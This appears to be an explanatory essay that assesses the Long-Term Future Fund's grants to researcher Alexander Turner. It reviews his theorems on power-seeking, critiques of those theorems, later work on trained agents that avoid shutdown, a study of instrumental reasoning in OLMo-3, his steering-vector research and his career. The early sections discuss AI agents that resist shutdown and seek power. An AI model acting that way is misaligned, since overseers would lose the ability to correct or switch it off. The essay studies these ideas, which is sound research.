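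The example with four end states has the same weakness. If the modeller splits A into four versions that differ only in some trivial detail, and the agent can choose among them, there are four end states on the left and three on the right, so 4/7 of the assignments favour left. The proof is still sound, but the answer has flipped because the modeller described the world differently. One could reasonably assume that any realistic goal would value the four versions of A almost equally, but the counting argument was supposed to work without assumptions about which goals are realistic.

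Thorstad's third challenge is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on permutations of them. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. The opposite preference is a permutation of his own, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have ended up with it, and giving him the option to blackmail or murder her would hardly make him more dangerous. He expects the same to be true of a highly intelligent system with decent training. For support, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a more capable agent would do when acting on its own. His underlying point is stronger, because the theorems don't model how training shapes values.

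*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar criticism about resistance to shutdown. It argues that self-preservation may be useful for many goals, but that strong further premises, which still need support, are needed to conclude that systems will be catastrophically difficult to switch off.

### What survives, and attempts to go further

In the environments the theorems cover, an agent with no survival instinct will avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of its rewards, because being shut down rules out so many other outcomes. This answers the objection that power-seeking is only a human instinct projected onto machines.

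Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, generalised this by replacing the reinforcement-learning setting with decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to a final outcome. His "random agent" maximises the expected value of a goal generated at random, by a method that favours no outcome over another. If one option allows everything a second option does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the first option widens the possibilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Survival and free information fit this pattern fairly well.

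But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proved that in such cases no notion of power can rank all of an agent's options without information about its goals. The prediction becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, since an agent that could bring about almost anything could get close to its favourite outcome, whatever that was. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also began with randomly selected desires and found only biases, such as those towards leaving less to chance and preserving one's desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow found a bias towards keeping options open too, but argued that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer others to interact with. Random goals are a fair way to represent ignorance, but we can infer little from them about a system whose makers have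 spent months shaping its goals.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to bring training into the theory by considering all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin always sits at the end of the level during training. An agent whose goal is the coin behaves the same as one whose goal is the end of the level until someone moves the coin. Training data rule out many goals, but they don't directly constrain the rewards of states the agent has never visited, so the swapping argument still works for those states.

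Suppose such an agent, in a new situation, can either shut down or carry on, and can reach n states that it could keep returning to. If it values the future highly enough, carrying on is optimal under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit its training. With three such states that is 3/4, as in the earlier example, and with nine it is 9/10. In this model, shutdown gives its reward only once, the other states can give theirs repeatedly, and no reward is negative. Shutting down can therefore be optimal only under goals that give the off state a higher reward than any of those n states.

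This is the most direct published reply to the objection about training, and Krakovna and Kramar openly stated its assumptions. They assumed that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit, and that nothing the agent saw in training is reachable from the new situation. Thorstad disputes the random choice. Trained networks are useful largely because they apply what they have learned to unfamiliar cases, so an agent that has learned to accept shutdown in a thousand situations may well accept it in the next. CoinRun shows that they can also carry over the wrong thing. The theorem doesn't determine which will happen, because that depends on the network and its training, and the model includes neither.

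*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) measures instrumental reasoning in OLMo-3, an openly available language model, at successive stages of training. RLVR is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from checking whether an answer is correct. At each stage, the model answers prompts from six categories based on the classic instrumental goals, and a second model scores each answer between 0 and 1 for signs of such reasoning. Researchers can then compare stages by the share of answers that score above 0.5. The theorems leave open whether training makes such reasoning more common, and this method tests that only in what the model writes. Whether a model reasons about avoiding shutdown in a test answer might not show whether it would resist shutdown.

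## Whether the grant succeeded

After its first grant for Turner's work, the Long-Term Future Fund approved five more. The later amounts in this table come from the fund's payout reports: EA Funds' *September 2020* and *May 2021*, and Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023*.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2019 | $30,000 | Thesis on mild optimization and corrigibility |
| January 2020 | $30,000 | When and why AI designs seek power |
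| Spring 2021 | $30,000 | Formalising the side-effect problem |
| 2022 | $31,500 | Supplement to a fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley |
| 2023 | $115,411 | Steering vectors, for a team of five |
| 2023 | $220,000 | A year's stipend for shard theory and for studying the inner workings of networks trained by reinforcement learning |

The fund announced the second grant in September 2020 but dated it January. The money was for living expenses and tuition during Turner's doctorate.

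### The fund's own verdict

Habryka still had high-level concerns when he wrote up the second grant for EA Funds, but he had followed Turner's work closely and was happy with its quality. He had become more confident that Turner knew about the philosophical problems with impact measures and would handle them well. He was also more open to the approach yielding something interesting. Other researchers kept giving him good reports, and several people told him that Turner's work had influenced their thinking. He particularly liked the effort Turner had put into explaining his ideas in *Reframing Impact*, because researchers often leave their ideas in a clumsy form that others find hard to use.

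The 2021 renewal adds little evidence. Habryka wrote in the EA Funds report that he had not investigated it in much more detail, quoted his two earlier write-ups at length and said he had made no substantial updates since September. His one new point was that Turner had helped other promising researchers get started in alignment.

By 2023 Habryka thought the grants to Turner were "probably among the best grants the LTFF has made in recent years". He was still not excited about the power-seeking work or about shard theory, Turner's newer idea that people and trained networks have many goals that different situations activate, rather than one fixed goal. But Turner kept getting more out of these directions than Habryka expected, and he thought it especially important to reward work that proved him partly wrong. He regretted the formal, academic presentation of the power-seeking theorems, which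 he thought had led people to read too much into them.

Habryka was judging grants he had recommended himself, but his verdict is more credible than most such verdicts because he admitted a mistake and criticised the work he was praising. However, he said he had no space to explain how Turner's research had changed his views, so readers of Bergal and colleagues cannot check his reasoning. His list of Turner's earlier grants starts in 2020, so his praise doesn't strictly cover the 2019 grant, though he may have forgotten it.

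The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Alexander Turner* page credits Turner with an excellent track record and cites his work on power-seeking, his work on steering models and his mentoring. It leaves out AUP, which had helped him win the first grant. According to a note on the page, the same team made the $220,000 grant at the LTFF, so the praise is not an independent second opinion. When the LTFF closed in 2026, some of its managers planned to continue part-time at the other fund. The manager who announced the closure in *Closing the LTFF* did not want a new team to take over the name, because the track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement". In Turner's case, those people were Habryka and the researchers he consulted.

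It is also unclear how much of the largest grant Turner used. When the fund wrote its report in mid-2023, it had approved the $220,000 but not paid it, and Turner was working at Google DeepMind by November. He presumably received some of the money, since the AI Risk Mitigation Fund attributes one paper to the grant, but neither funder says whether he drew the full year's stipend.

### Sempere's review

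Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page mentions an outside evaluation of the whole LTFF in 2023, after which Giving What We Can decided to rely on the fund for its recommendations. Earlier, in June 2021, Nuño Sempere, a forecasting researcher, looked at individual grants in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). The fund had given him $41,337 for his own research, according to EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020), so he was not a complete outsider.

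Sempere searched for each grantee from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. He consulted few people and aimed to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time. He rated 23 grants and left out five more, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

| Sempere's rating | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
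| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

When a reader asked what "expected" meant, Sempere replied that he had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose the fund gave for it, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. Turner would probably have done well by this standard, since his change of plan was productive. By June 2021 he had published the SafeLife experiments and a first version of the power-seeking paper.

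Sempere has not said publicly whether he agreed. His public review discusses only two grantees by name: Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, and Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who ran a community hub in Moscow. Sempere showed the other assessments to some of the fund's managers but did not publish them, because he worried that a bad public rating would hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and that some of his ratings might be wrong. Turner may have a rating in the private version, or he may be one of the five grantees Sempere left out, so the public review is not evidence that his grant succeeded.

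In the comments, Sempere wrote that individuals pursuing research, as Turner was, had mostly done "legibly well", meaning that an outsider could see their results. Those who hadn't seemed to him to have had vaguer plans, though he added that he might be calling a plan vague because it had failed. He had also noticed that people with experience of what they proposed to do did much better, which suggested a pattern in which people first work for nothing, show that they can do the work, and then get paid. Turner fits this pattern. He had already shown that he could do the work by the time he applied, which makes his grant look less like a long shot.

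Eleven of the 23 grants met or exceeded expectations. Sempere was disappointed at first, but he thought the result might suit hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures. One commenter thought so many successes suggested that the fund was too cautious. The ratings cannot resolve this disagreement because they don't measure how much good each grant did. Another commenter pointed out that a single grant could account for 99 per cent of the total impact, and that it could be one that did less well than hoped. Sempere agreed that this was a weakness of the review.

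For the same reason, Turner's success is weak evidence about how the fund's other grants turned out. These include a $71,000 grant for advice on regulating American prediction markets. Linchuan Zhang, the manager who evaluated that grant, was "still a bit confused" in hindsight about how happy to be with it.

### What the first $30,000 bought

AUP predates the first grant, which covered the period from April 2019. The second grant followed in January 2020. In the nine months between them, Turner published much of *Reframing Impact* and, in the autumn, began his work on power-seeking. The second grant paid for more of that work, and he had received a third by the time NeurIPS accepted his paper on power-seeking in 2021. At most, the 2019 grant helped him explain AUP and do the first few months of work on power-seeking.

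Even that overstates the grant's effect, because Turner would have done some research alongside his teaching anyway. In the EA Funds report, Adam Gleave, a fund manager who was then a doctoral student at CHAI, roughly estimated the cost of extra research time for an Oxford student who wanted to spend a grant on things like office equipment, a cleaner and meals that needed no cooking. Gleave guessed that $20,000 a year would buy two to eight extra hours of productive work a week, or roughly $50 to $200 an hour.

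The grant replaced Turner's teaching work, so a second estimate can start from the hours he would have spent on it. The figures below assume 20 hours a week, a common load for an American teaching assistant, and 11-week terms. Turner had asked for funding for one or more terms, and about three would fit before the second grant.

| Basis of the estimate | Hours bought with $30,000 | Cost per hour |
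|---|---|---|
| Gleave's lower figure | 150 | $200 |
| Gleave's higher figure | 600 | $50 |
| One term without teaching | 220 | $136 |
| Three terms without teaching | 660 | $45 |

The two methods give similar estimates, between about one and four months of full-time work. Gleave said he would be very excited to buy an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time for $50, weakly favour it at $100 and lean against it at $200. These figures could be four times higher or lower for a particular person. By that standard, the grant was reasonable for an average student and cheap for one who later wrote two NeurIPS spotlight papers.

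Habryka had argued that a promising idea is generally more valuable to pursue when many people doubt it, because nobody else is likely to do so. That applies well to the power-seeking theorems, which might not exist if Turner had never worked on them, since he knew of only one earlier attempt to prove anything similar. But how much difference the grant made depends on whether he would have worked on them without it, and he probably would have, somewhat later or with less time to develop them.

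In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Turner recalled thinking that he would rather be expelled than miss a CHAI internship in 2018. That thought gave him the courage to leave computational chemistry and find an advisor who would let him work on AI safety, "funding be damned". He made this choice before the LTFF paid him anything. Gleave thought this was typical, writing that people already in a doctoral programme are very likely to continue in the field and that the fund quite rarely changed the course of someone's career. The best argument that the first grant had a larger effect is that it led to the others, and together they supported Turner for much of his doctorate. There is no public evidence on whether another funder would have supported him instead.

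The grant is also a poor test of funding independent researchers, although people sometimes group it with such grants. Gleave set a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. Daniel Eth, a guest manager in the same round, feared that independent researchers would lose touch with what their field needed, get little feedback and produce good work that few people noticed. Turner had an advisor, co-authors and conference reviewers, and he already posted his ideas where critics could find them. His success is therefore some evidence about the value of freeing a capable student from teaching, but little evidence about the three researchers Alex Zhu supported in the same round, who worked alone. The 2023 stipend was closer to a grant for independent work, but by then Turner had a doctorate and several years of published results.

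### Turner's account of his doctorate

Turner judged the research more harshly than his funders did. He wrote in 2022 that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking "way earlier", and called AUP "pointless for AGI alignment". He had stayed with these subjects partly because they were comfortable, with clear boundaries, and because proving another theorem felt good whether or not anyone needed it. In the summer of 2019, during the first grant, Daniel Filan had advised him to put together a picture of the whole alignment problem. Turner felt unready and told himself he should read more papers first, which he later called a rationalization.

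Habryka justified the grant by Turner's way of working, so it is awkward that Turner came to regret some of it. The textbook reviews had impressed Habryka as a way into the field, but Turner came to think that he had studied so much mathematics partly because he felt he had to catch up with better-known thinkers. He also regretted worrying too much about upvotes and about leaving himself open to criticism. He was still proud of the mathematics he had learned, and Habryka had credited him with developing his own ideas before he finished the background reading.

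One reader thought Turner was being too hard on himself. In this reader's view, it is normal and sensible for a student to try to catch up with experts, build credibility and defer to people who know more, and normal to grow out of this near the end of a doctorate. If that is right, Turner's account is better evidence that he had matured than that the fund had misjudged him.

In the replies to *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, a researcher who had also given up impact measures asked why Turner regretted his work on the power-seeking theorems. Turner answered that the work was better than nothing, but that he could not imagine anyone looking back and saying that alignment would have gone unsolved without it. The researcher could imagine that, because others might build on the formalism to design systems without incentives to seek power. The researcher had already found a more modest use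 for the paper, often sending colleagues at DeepMind to it because machine-learning specialists took a formal conference paper more seriously than the older, informal arguments.

This reader valued the paper in large part for the formal style that Habryka regretted. Both could be right, since a proof can persuade specialists that a problem deserves attention and also leave them with too strong an idea of what it proves. The reader's account matters in judging the grant because it describes an effect on people outside the circle that funded Turner. But it is one person's report, about a paper that took two years and at least two grants to finish.

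### Steering vectors and Google DeepMind

Turner's later work is better evidence for Habryka's original bet that a good researcher would move on from a bad direction. In early 2022 Quintin Pope brought him the questions that led to shard theory, and Turner lost faith in the older approaches. At the end of that year he turned to experiments. He said he did so because AI was moving quickly, he was tired of arguing on LessWrong, and the researcher Andrew Critch had persuaded him that people would listen to his theories only after he had done something they couldn't do.

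Turner steered neural networks by changing their activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. He started with a small network that guided a mouse to cheese in a maze. He found a pattern of activations associated with the cheese, and when he subtracted it, the mouse went elsewhere. He and his team then ran a language model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference between the activations. Adding this difference, called a *steering vector*, to the model's activations as it generated text made the text more positive without retraining.

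Turner had seen the method work on only a few mazes when he gave it a 60 per cent chance of being a big deal for language models. It inspired dozens of follow-up papers in 2023 and 2024, but he and Mark Kurzeja failed when they tried to use it at Google DeepMind to raise the benchmark scores of Gemini, the company's language model. Still, the work was practical, other researchers took it up quickly, and even Habryka liked the direction. The LTFF helped pay for the work with the $115,411 team grant, so the 2019 grant deserves at most a small, indirect share of the credit.

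Turner has also mentored junior researchers since winter 2023 at MATS, a programme that pairs them with experienced people in alignment. One of his teams developed gradient routing, which confines what a network learns from selected data to one part of the network, so that developers can later remove that part. The LTFF also supported this work indirectly by giving MATS $316,000 in June 2022, as Bergal and colleagues reported. At DeepMind, Turner worked on training models to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt, such as signs of the user's beliefs or special wording wrapped around a harmful request.

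Turner resigned from Google DeepMind after Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful government purpose, with no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance, according to the OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026). Turner wrote in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) that he had spent months trying to stop the company. He first campaigned against Google's sale of cloud services to parts of the Department of Homeland Security, after the department's officers had killed at least two people that January, and later against the military contract too.
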